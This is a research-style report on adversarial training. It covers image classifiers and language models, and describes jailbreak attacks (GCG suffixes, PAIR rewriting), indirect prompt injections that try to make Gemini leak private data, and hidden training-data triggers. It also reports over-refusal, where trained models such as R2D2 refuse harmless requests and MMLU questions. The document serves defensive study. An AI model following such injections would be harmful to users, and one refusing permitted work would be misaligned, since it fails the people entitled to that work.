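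| Training method | Extra images | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 95.2 | 0.8 |
| PGD | No | 87.3 | 45.8 |
| TRADES | No | 84.0 | 55.4 |
| Ordinary self-training | Yes | 96.4 | 0.3 |
| Robust self-training with PGD | Yes | 91.8 | 58.5 |
| Robust self-training with TRADES | Yes | 89.7 | 63.1 |

Compared with ordinary training on the labelled images alone, PGD training lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 points without extra images and by 3.4 points with robust self-training, which uses them. Extra images also improve ordinary training, so compared with ordinary self-training the loss is 4.6 points. The figures for PGD without extra images match those Mądry and colleagues published for their own network, so that baseline may differ from the self-trained network in more than its training data.

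The loss in accuracy also depends on which changes the network is trained to withstand. When Raghunathan and colleagues trained networks to withstand rotations and small shifts of the image, accuracy on unaltered images rose from 94.6% to 95.0%, and to 95.8% with robust self-training.

Yang and colleagues also point to poor generalisation, meaning that a network does much worse on new images than on its training images. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 99.84% of clean training images, and about 93% of them under a ten-step PGD attack. On test images, the figures were 83.51% and 43.51%. The network's accuracy and robustness on training images fit the finite-data account but don't prove it, because a large network can memorise those images without learning a rule that would be robust on new ones.

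If poor generalisation is the problem, standard ways of improving it should help. Adding dropout to robust self-training on SVHN, with labelled images only, raised clean accuracy from 92.39% to 95.19%, compared with 96.66% for ordinary training with dropout. Robust accuracy also rose, from 51.39% to 55.22%. The benefit was smaller on CIFAR-10, where dropout raised the clean accuracy of PGD training from 83.51% to 85.20%, still far below the 93.87% of an ordinary network with dropout. Robust accuracy fell slightly.

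### How TRADES sets the balance

PGD training has no setting that says how much clean accuracy to give up for robustness. TRADES, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, adds one. It starts from the fact that an attack can succeed on two groups of inputs:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

Natural error is the share of inputs that the network misclassifies without any attack. Boundary error is the share that it classifies correctly but that lie within the perturbation budget of the decision boundary. The training objective has a term for each:

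min over θ of E[ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over δ ∈ S of L(f(x), f(x + δ)) ].

Here f(x) is the network's list of class probabilities, and L measures how far one set of probabilities is from another or from the label. The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second penalizes differences between the network's outputs on the clean and attacked images, which pushes the boundary away from the data. It doesn't use the label, so it also works on unlabelled images. The attack starts from a tiny random change because at the original image the two outputs are identical and the gradient is zero.

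The factor 1/λ sets how heavily the loss penalizes sensitivity to attacks. Suppose one network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on a clean image and 0.6 after the attack, while another gives it 0.7 and 0.6. With two classes, and with the second term measuring disagreement by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the first network has a clean loss of 0.105 and a disagreement of 0.226, and the second has 0.357 and 0.022. When 1/λ is 1, the total losses are 0.33 and 0.38, so training pushes toward the first network, which is more confident on the clean image. When 1/λ is 6, the totals are 1.46 and 0.49, so training pushes toward the second, whose prediction changes less under attack.

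Zhang and colleagues varied this factor for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of about 8/255. The table gives accuracies in percent, and the attack uses 20 PGD steps.

| 1/λ | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 |
| 0.4 | 87.91 | 41.50 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 |
| 2 | 85.22 | 48.22 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 |

As the factor rises, the network loses more clean accuracy for each point of robust accuracy it gains. Raising the factor from 0.1 to 1 added 18 points of robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy by about four points, while raising it from 2 to 5 added only 2.4 points and lowered clean accuracy by 3.5. On MNIST with a budget of 0.1, raising the factor from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

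On a wide residual network, TRADES with a factor of 6 had 84.92% clean accuracy and 56.61% accuracy against PGD, compared with 87.30% and 47.04% for Mądry's PGD training. Its natural error was 2.4 points higher than PGD training's, and its boundary error was 12 points lower, at 28.3% instead of 40.3%. With a factor of 1, TRADES had higher accuracy than PGD training both on clean inputs (88.64%) and against PGD (49.14%). At least a small part of the clean accuracy lost in PGD training can therefore be recovered without extra data.

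### When adversarial examples improve ordinary accuracy

Some methods use adversarial examples mainly to improve accuracy on unaltered inputs. The best-known one for images is AdvProp, which Xie, Tan and colleagues introduced in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2019). They blame the usual loss of accuracy on batch normalisation, because it adjusts a network's internal values using their mean and spread across the whole batch. Suppose one of these values averages 2 on clean images and 4 on adversarial ones. In an evenly mixed batch, normalisation subtracts 3, which is wrong for both. AdvProp keeps separate statistics for clean and adversarial images but uses nearly all the same weights for both. After training, it discards the adversarial statistics.

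AdvProp raised the clean accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, one of the most accurate ImageNet networks of the time, from 84.5% to 85.2%. The gains were larger on harder test sets, including seven points on ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that ordinary networks tend to misclassify. These test sets contain no attacks tailored to the network, so the gains are not evidence of robust accuracy.

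In language tasks, a model first turns each word or part of a word into a list of numbers, called an embedding. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) perturbs these numbers and leaves the text unchanged. It adjusts the perturbation over several gradient steps, keeping its Euclidean length within a limit, then averages the parameter gradients from all the steps and updates the model once. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, this raised the average score of BERT-base from 78.3 to 79.4 and that of the stronger RoBERTa-large from 88.5 to 88.8. Perturbed embeddings usually don't correspond to actual words, so improving the model by training on them doesn't show that it can cope with altered text.

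Adversarial training can also help a network that will later learn a different task. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) retrained ImageNet networks on 12 other image datasets. This is called transfer learning, and it is unrelated to the transfer of adversarial examples between networks. The robust networks were less accurate than ordinary networks on ImageNet but often more accurate on the new datasets. This held whether the researchers retrained only the last layer or the whole network. The best perturbation budget varied between datasets, so anyone using the method may have to try several.

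AdvProp and FreeLB raised scores by about one point or less on the tasks the networks were trained for, and the stronger language model gained less than the weaker one. Salman's networks lost accuracy on their original task, and the benefit appeared only after further training. In all three cases, adversarial examples helped the network learn something useful about ordinary inputs, but none shows that a network can keep high robust accuracy at a budget like 8/255 without losing clean accuracy on the same task.

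### The size of the gap in 2026

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the clean accuracy of all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with that of ordinary models. In each of four categories, the ten most robust models were on average 4.6 to 15.1 percentage points less accurate than the median ordinary model. The ordinary models came from public leaderboards, and the medians exclude those marked as using extra training data.

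This comparison mixes the effect of adversarial training with differences in architecture, because the leaderboards contain newer and larger designs, while most robust CIFAR models are wide residual networks. Bunzel therefore also looked up the accuracy of an ordinary network with the same or a similar architecture for each robust model. The table compares the ten most robust models with both references. The matched reference is the median over all robust models in the category, not just the top ten, so the last column is only a rough estimate.

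| Category | Top ten, clean (%) | Median ordinary model (%) | Gap (points) | Matched architecture (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, max norm | 93.65 | 98.70 | 5.1 | 96.00 | 2.4 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean | 93.80 | 98.70 | 4.9 | 95.34 | 1.5 |
| CIFAR-100, max norm | 74.87 | 90.00 | 15.1 | 80.75 | 5.9 |
| ImageNet, max norm | 77.94 | 82.50 | 4.6 | 83.12 | 5.2 |

Architecture seems to explain at least half of the gap on the CIFAR datasets and none of it on ImageNet. But the matched figures may understate how much accuracy adversarial training loses. Many of the best robust CIFAR models trained on millions of generated images, while the ordinary networks come from older papers and standard code collections. The top ten also include models that add to plain adversarial training, such as MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one.

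The average gap is larger across all the robust models, including old and weak ones. Bunzel found an ordinary network with exactly the same architecture for only 90 of the 186 models, and only ten of those were for CIFAR-100. Among these matched pairs, the average gap was 7.9 points for CIFAR-10 in the max norm, 14.0 for CIFAR-100 and 8.5 for ImageNet.

The filter for extra data is also unreliable, since the best ordinary ImageNet model with or without it is CoCa (91.0% accuracy), which trained on a huge collection of outside images. The CIFAR leaderboards list only 20 to 22 models, so a few entries can shift the median. Some of the paper's captions also contradict its tables. One caption puts a ceiling of 64% on the clean accuracy of robust CIFAR-10 models, but the ten most robust average 93.65%. Bunzel did not train any networks and notes that a fair estimate would require testing ordinary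 and robust versions of each architecture under the same conditions.

Robust networks have become more accurate on clean images over time, though the exact size of the gap is less clear. The average clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those from 2024. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 86.99% to 91.42% over the same years. The best robust accuracies also rose, which means that much of the loss in clean accuracy in early robust networks came from their training methods, data and architectures.

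## Adversarial training of language models

A language model splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and produces a response one token at a time. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a harmful answer anyway. In an indirect prompt injection, a model working for a user reads an email or web page and follows instructions that an attacker hid in it. In adversarial training, developers search for inputs like these while training the model and teach it to respond to them correctly.

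### What changes when the input is text

FGSM can make a pixel slightly brighter, but tokens are discrete and can't be changed slightly. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token suffixes that an attacker could add to a prompt. The attacker can use the gradient to find promising replacements, but then has to run the model to test them.

Text also has no equivalent of a small pixel budget. Limiting the number of added tokens does little to limit how much the meaning can change, since the single word "not" can reverse a request that ten random tokens may leave intact. Researchers therefore have to check separately that the original label still applies. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) designed two of their tasks so that the attack could not change the correct answer. For the other tasks, they checked a random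 sample of attacked texts by hand.

A spam filter's decision boundary separates two labels, as it does for images. For a chat model, the boundary of interest usually separates refusing from complying, and the model can do either in countless ways. Researchers often pick one refusal, y, and one harmful response, ŷ, and compare the probabilities f(y|x) and f(ŷ|x) that the model assigns them after the prompt x. The difference log f(y|x) − log f(ŷ|x) works like a score margin, but only for those two responses.

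### What survives of the near-boundary argument

The original label can be more reliable for text than for images. A harmful request followed by meaningless tokens is the same request, so the model should still refuse it. The label is less certain when an attack rewrites the whole prompt, because the new version may ask for something harmless.

There is also direct evidence that models learn more from hard examples. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to refuse harmful requests, with and without attacking the requests first. They tested each version with GCG, an attack that uses gradients to choose a suffix to add to the prompt. Training without attacks lowered GCG's success rate by 2.5 percentage points, or one prompt out of 40. Training with a one-step attack lowered it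 by 62.5 points.

Prompts near the decision boundary are harder to identify than images near it, because there is no agreed measure of distance between texts. Easy examples also matter more for language models than for image classifiers. A model trained only on harmful requests can get a low loss by refusing everything, much as Mądry's smallest networks predicted the same digit for every image. Most methods therefore add ordinary conversations to the training data.

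### Prompts, embeddings and activations

The most direct training data are attack prompts that people or other models have found to work. An attacker could actually send these prompts, but they take a long time to find. *PIPETTE* (2026) notes that writing injections by hand doesn't scale, so companies commonly use an automated attacker to find them and then train on the successful ones. They can train the model to imitate a good response, reward it for preferring that response to the hijacked one, or have it copy a teacher model that saw the prompt without the injection. They can also use reinforcement learning to reward the model for completing the user's task.

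A second approach, used in FreeLB, perturbs the tokens' embeddings. Embeddings are vectors of real numbers that can change by small amounts, so PGD works on them almost as it does on pixels. FreeLB helped models handle ordinary text better. Xhonneux's group wanted to know whether training on perturbed embeddings also protects against attacks made of real words.

Latent adversarial training perturbs the model's internal activations instead of its input. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) treats the model as two parts, one that turns the prompt into activations and one that turns the activations into a response. PGD changes the activations, with a limit on the Euclidean size of the change, and training teaches the second part to respond harmlessly anyway. This is meant to prevent failures that nobody has found a prompt for, such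 as a response to a hidden trigger planted in the training data. However, some of the perturbed activations may be impossible to produce with any prompt.

### The embedding method step by step

The method developed by Xhonneux and colleagues closely follows adversarial training for images:

1. Take a harmful request x, a harmful response ŷ, and the refusal y, which is always "Sorry, I can't do that."
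2. Replace each token of x with its embedding, and allow a perturbation δᵢ of length up to ε for each one.
3. Take ten steps of δ ← δ + α·sign(∇ log f(ŷ | x + δ)), which make the harmful response more likely, while keeping every δᵢ within its limit.
4. Hold δ fixed and update the model to make the refusal more likely and the harmful response less likely.
5. Train on ordinary conversations too, and repeat with new attacks on the updated model.

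The attack in step 3 is PGD aimed at a particular wrong answer. Depending on the model, ε was between 0.05 and 0.3 times the average length of an embedding.

In the first version, called CAT, the loss is

−½ log f(y | x + δ) + ½ log f(ŷ | x + δ) − log f(y′ | x′),

where x′ and y′ are an ordinary prompt and its response. The second term has no lower limit. Reducing the harmful response's probability from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ lowers its logarithm by another 6.9, although the response was already very unlikely. In early experiments this term tended to dominate, and the models stopped answering harmless requests. CAT therefore nearly ignores further reductions past a cut-off, and uses seven ordinary examples for every harmful one.

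The second version, CAPO, needs no ordinary conversations. It compares the trained model with the original one, f₀, and minimises (h − 1/(2β))², where

h = log[f(y | x + δ)/f(ŷ | x + δ)] − log[f₀(y | x)/f₀(ŷ | x)].

With β = 0.25, the loss is lowest when h = 2. The ratio by which the trained model favours the refusal under attack should then be e², or about 7.4, times the original model's ratio without an attack. Increasing h beyond 2 raises the loss, so training does not push the model to refuse ever more strongly.

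The embedding attack needs 20 forward and backward passes per example, while R2D2, an earlier method by Mazeika and colleagues that trains on GCG suffixes, needs 2,570. A full R2D2 training run took at least 299 times as many passes as a run with CAT or CAPO.

### Does the robustness carry over to real text?

The table compares models before and after training. PAIR is an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the prompt. Each attack was tried on 40 harmful requests. MMLU measures knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and MT-Bench scores conversations out of 10. The other columns are percentages.

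| Model and training | MMLU | MT-Bench | Harmless requests answered | GCG success | PAIR success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, original | 69.4 | 8.14 | 97.5 | 25 | 40 |
| Phi-3-mini, CAT | 67.3 | 7.39 | 65 | 5 | 40 |
| Phi-3-mini, CAPO | 67.2 | 7.53 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral-7B, original | 54.3 | 6.74 | 100 | 87.5 | 90 |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 50.7 | 5.81 | 100 | 17.5 | 77.5 |
| Zephyr-7B, original | 60.3 | 7.28 | 100 | 75 | 87.5 |
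| Zephyr-7B, embedding attacks | 56.7 | 5.51 | 99 | 5 | 10 |
| Zephyr-7B, R2D2 | 61.7 | 5.74 | 42.5 | 0 | 60 |

Training on perturbed embeddings protected every model against GCG, although the training never included a GCG suffix. Protection against PAIR was less consistent. CAT did not change PAIR's success rate on Phi-3-mini and changed it only slightly on Mistral-7B, perhaps because PAIR rewrites the prompt, which changes it far more than small shifts to each embedding do. CAPO stopped every GCG and PAIR attack on Phi-3-mini, but the test used only 40 requests, so the attacks' true success rate could plausibly be as high as about 7%.

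Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG. Their p-value of 0.0075 implies that the correlation was computed from only about four models. When they removed the limit on the perturbation's size, the embedding attack broke every model, so the protection holds only within a certain distance, as it does for images.

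The one-step version lowered GCG's success rate on Gemma to 7.5%, compared with 17.5% for the ten-step version, but it reduced general ability slightly more. The one-step version was tested only against GCG. Image networks trained with FGSM can look robust and then fail against PGD, and this experiment doesn't rule out the same problem.

Later work tries to explain and improve these results. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) gives a theory of why perturbing embeddings can protect against adversarial text prompts. According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), Fu and colleagues found in 2025 that training on adversarial suffixes of one length can protect against quadratically longer ones. *MixAT* (2025) adds some attacks made of real text to the embedding attacks while using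 a similar amount of compute.

### Refusing harmless requests

R2D2 had the highest MMLU score of the three Zephyr models in the table, yet it answered only 42.5% of harmless requests that had the same grammatical form as the harmful ones in its training data. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" It also answered some harmful requests if they were polite. The harmful training prompts were mostly commands, so the model had partly learnt to refuse commands instead of harmful content. Adding adversarial suffixes to these prompts during training did not fix this, because the suffixes left the prompts' grammar unchanged.

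Standard tests can miss excessive refusal. MMLU, for example, is usually run without the chat template, the formatting that marks which text is the user's. When Xhonneux and colleagues put the template back, R2D2 refused 308 of 5,700 MMLU questions and their own Zephyr model refused 217, while the original Zephyr refused none. After CAT, Phi-3-mini answered 65% of harmless requests, down from 97.5%.

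General ability also fell. The embedding methods lowered MMLU by about two to four points on the models in the table, and Zephyr-7B's MT-Bench score fell from 7.28 to 5.51. In other experiments with CAPO on Gemma, some settings made the model highly robust but left it with no useful ability, while others preserved its ability but gave little robustness.

### Larger models and more adversarial training

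Howe and colleagues studied whether larger language models are more robust. They mainly tested classifiers, for which it is clear whether an attack has succeeded. They used Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. The seven tasks included detecting spam, judging film reviews, choosing the more harmless of two replies and, for chat models, refusing harmful requests. They counted an attack as successful only if the model had been right beforehand.

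Size alone did not reliably make models more robust. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, one model was easier to attack than another despite having over 50 times as many parameters, and on a task that compared word lengths, size made no difference. Larger chat models refused more reliably under attack, but they had already received safety training.

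Each round of adversarial training added 200 newly attacked texts to a pool, then trained the classifier on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data. After five rounds, GCG's success rate on several tasks had fallen from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on clean texts usually stayed the same or improved. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given robustness, but they used more computation in total because each round took more.

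Training against GCG also protected against BEAST, a weaker attack that builds its suffix one token at a time. Training on random suffixes helped much less, lowering GCG's success rate from above 95% to below 75% on small models and helping large ones even less. This resembles Goodfellow's result that training on random noise barely protected an MNIST network against FGSM.

Robustness to GCG also depended on where the attack added its tokens. Adversarial training protected the models mostly at the end of the prompt, where the tokens had been during training. When the attack inserted them 90% of the way through the prompt, large models kept most of their robustness and small ones kept less. When the tokens came at the start, no model's robustness carried over reliably, though this test used only one run per model.

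Attackers can also use more computation. For every model size in the spam experiment, doubling the computation for adversarial training forced an attacker to use more computation to keep a 2% success rate, but less than twice as much. Defenders therefore had to increase their computation faster than attackers to hold the success rate at 2%. Larger models started from a better position, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually take less computation than attack if this trend continues. They extrapolate from classifiers and one main attack, and faster methods such as embedding attacks might change this result.

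### Google DeepMind's results with Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes adversarial training of a deployed model. It covers attacks that try to make Gemini send a user's private data to someone else. The developers generated varied conversations in which the model uses tools such as email, and ran automated attacks to find injections that worked. To produce correct responses, they repeated the attacked conversations with an added warning and kept only the responses that ignored the injection and did what the user had asked. They trained Gemini 2.5 on these examples and also used reinforcement learning against attacks.

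The table shows how often new attacks, made against each model, obtained a passport number. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool. TAP and Actor Critic write attacks in ordinary language, while Beam Search looks for strings of random tokens.

| Tool and attack | Gemini 2.0 (%) | Gemini 2.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Email, TAP | 99.8 | 53.6 |
| Email, Actor Critic | 66.2 | 40.8 |
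| Email, Beam Search | 74.8 | 4.2 |
| Calendar, TAP | 100 | 94.6 |
| Calendar, Actor Critic | 96.8 | 59.6 |
| Calendar, Beam Search | 98.6 | 0 |

The average fall was about 47 percentage points. After training, attacks with random tokens almost never succeeded, even on the tool left out of training, but TAP still succeeded almost every time on that tool. The comparison can't isolate the effect of adversarial training, because Gemini 2.5 was also a more capable model. The developers think this made it easier to attack with ordinary language, since models that follow instructions better can also follow injected ones better.

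Old attacks gave a much more favourable result. On 1,799 prompts with injections made against Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% to 18%. The developers say they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness if they had tested only these attacks. Adding a warning not to reveal private information reduced TAP's success with the calendar tool from 94.6% to 6.2% on Gemini 2.5. The same warning had reduced it to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, so most of the protection in this case came from the warning.

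Google DeepMind reports that adversarial training caused no unacceptable loss of general ability in Gemini 2.5, and cites the model's strong score on a public leaderboard where people compare chat models. It did not publish a comparison with a version trained without adversarial training, so a small loss could have gone unnoticed. Google DeepMind calls adversarial training necessary but not sufficient, partly because it tested the model with the same kinds of attack used in training.

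### Automated attackers at OpenAI and a test with an outside one

OpenAI trains the agent in its Atlas web browser against a language model that learns, through reinforcement learning, to write prompt injections. The attacker can try an injection in a simulator, read the agent's reasoning and actions, and revise the injection before using it. According to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), training prioritizes attacks that defeat the current agent. Adversarial training on images similarly uses fresh, hard examples. The company published no success rates and considers it unlikely that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection.

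In July 2026, OpenAI described a successor called GPT-Red, which trains at the same time as the models it attacks. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the defending models earn rewards both for resisting an attack and for completing their original task, so a model that refused everything would miss the second reward. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that GPT-Red found successful attacks in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers, and that failures on direct prompt injections fell sixfold for GPT-5.6 Sol. These are OpenAI's own figures, and GPT-5.6 Sol may differ from earlier models in ways other than this training.

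More than 100 contributors from AI companies, governments, universities and civil society helped set research priorities after a meeting that Singapore organised in May 2026. They considered adversarial training against diverse attacks a standard but flawed defence. Experts and attack algorithms could still consistently get past the safeguards of leading models, although developers had made this much harder.

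In one study, a web agent's robustness depended heavily on the attacker. *AdvSim2Real* (2026) trained the agent in a simulator against attackers that learnt alongside it, then tested it against Kimi-K3, a leading language model that had played no part in the training. Before adversarial training, the agent completed 74.89% of its tasks without attacks, 48.07% against the attackers from training and 23.00% against Kimi-K3. Three rounds of adversarial training raised its completion rate against Kimi-K3 to 30.72%, and 6.67 points of that gain came in the first round. Even after training, a single injection per task by Kimi-K3 lowered the agent's completion rate by at least 47 points.
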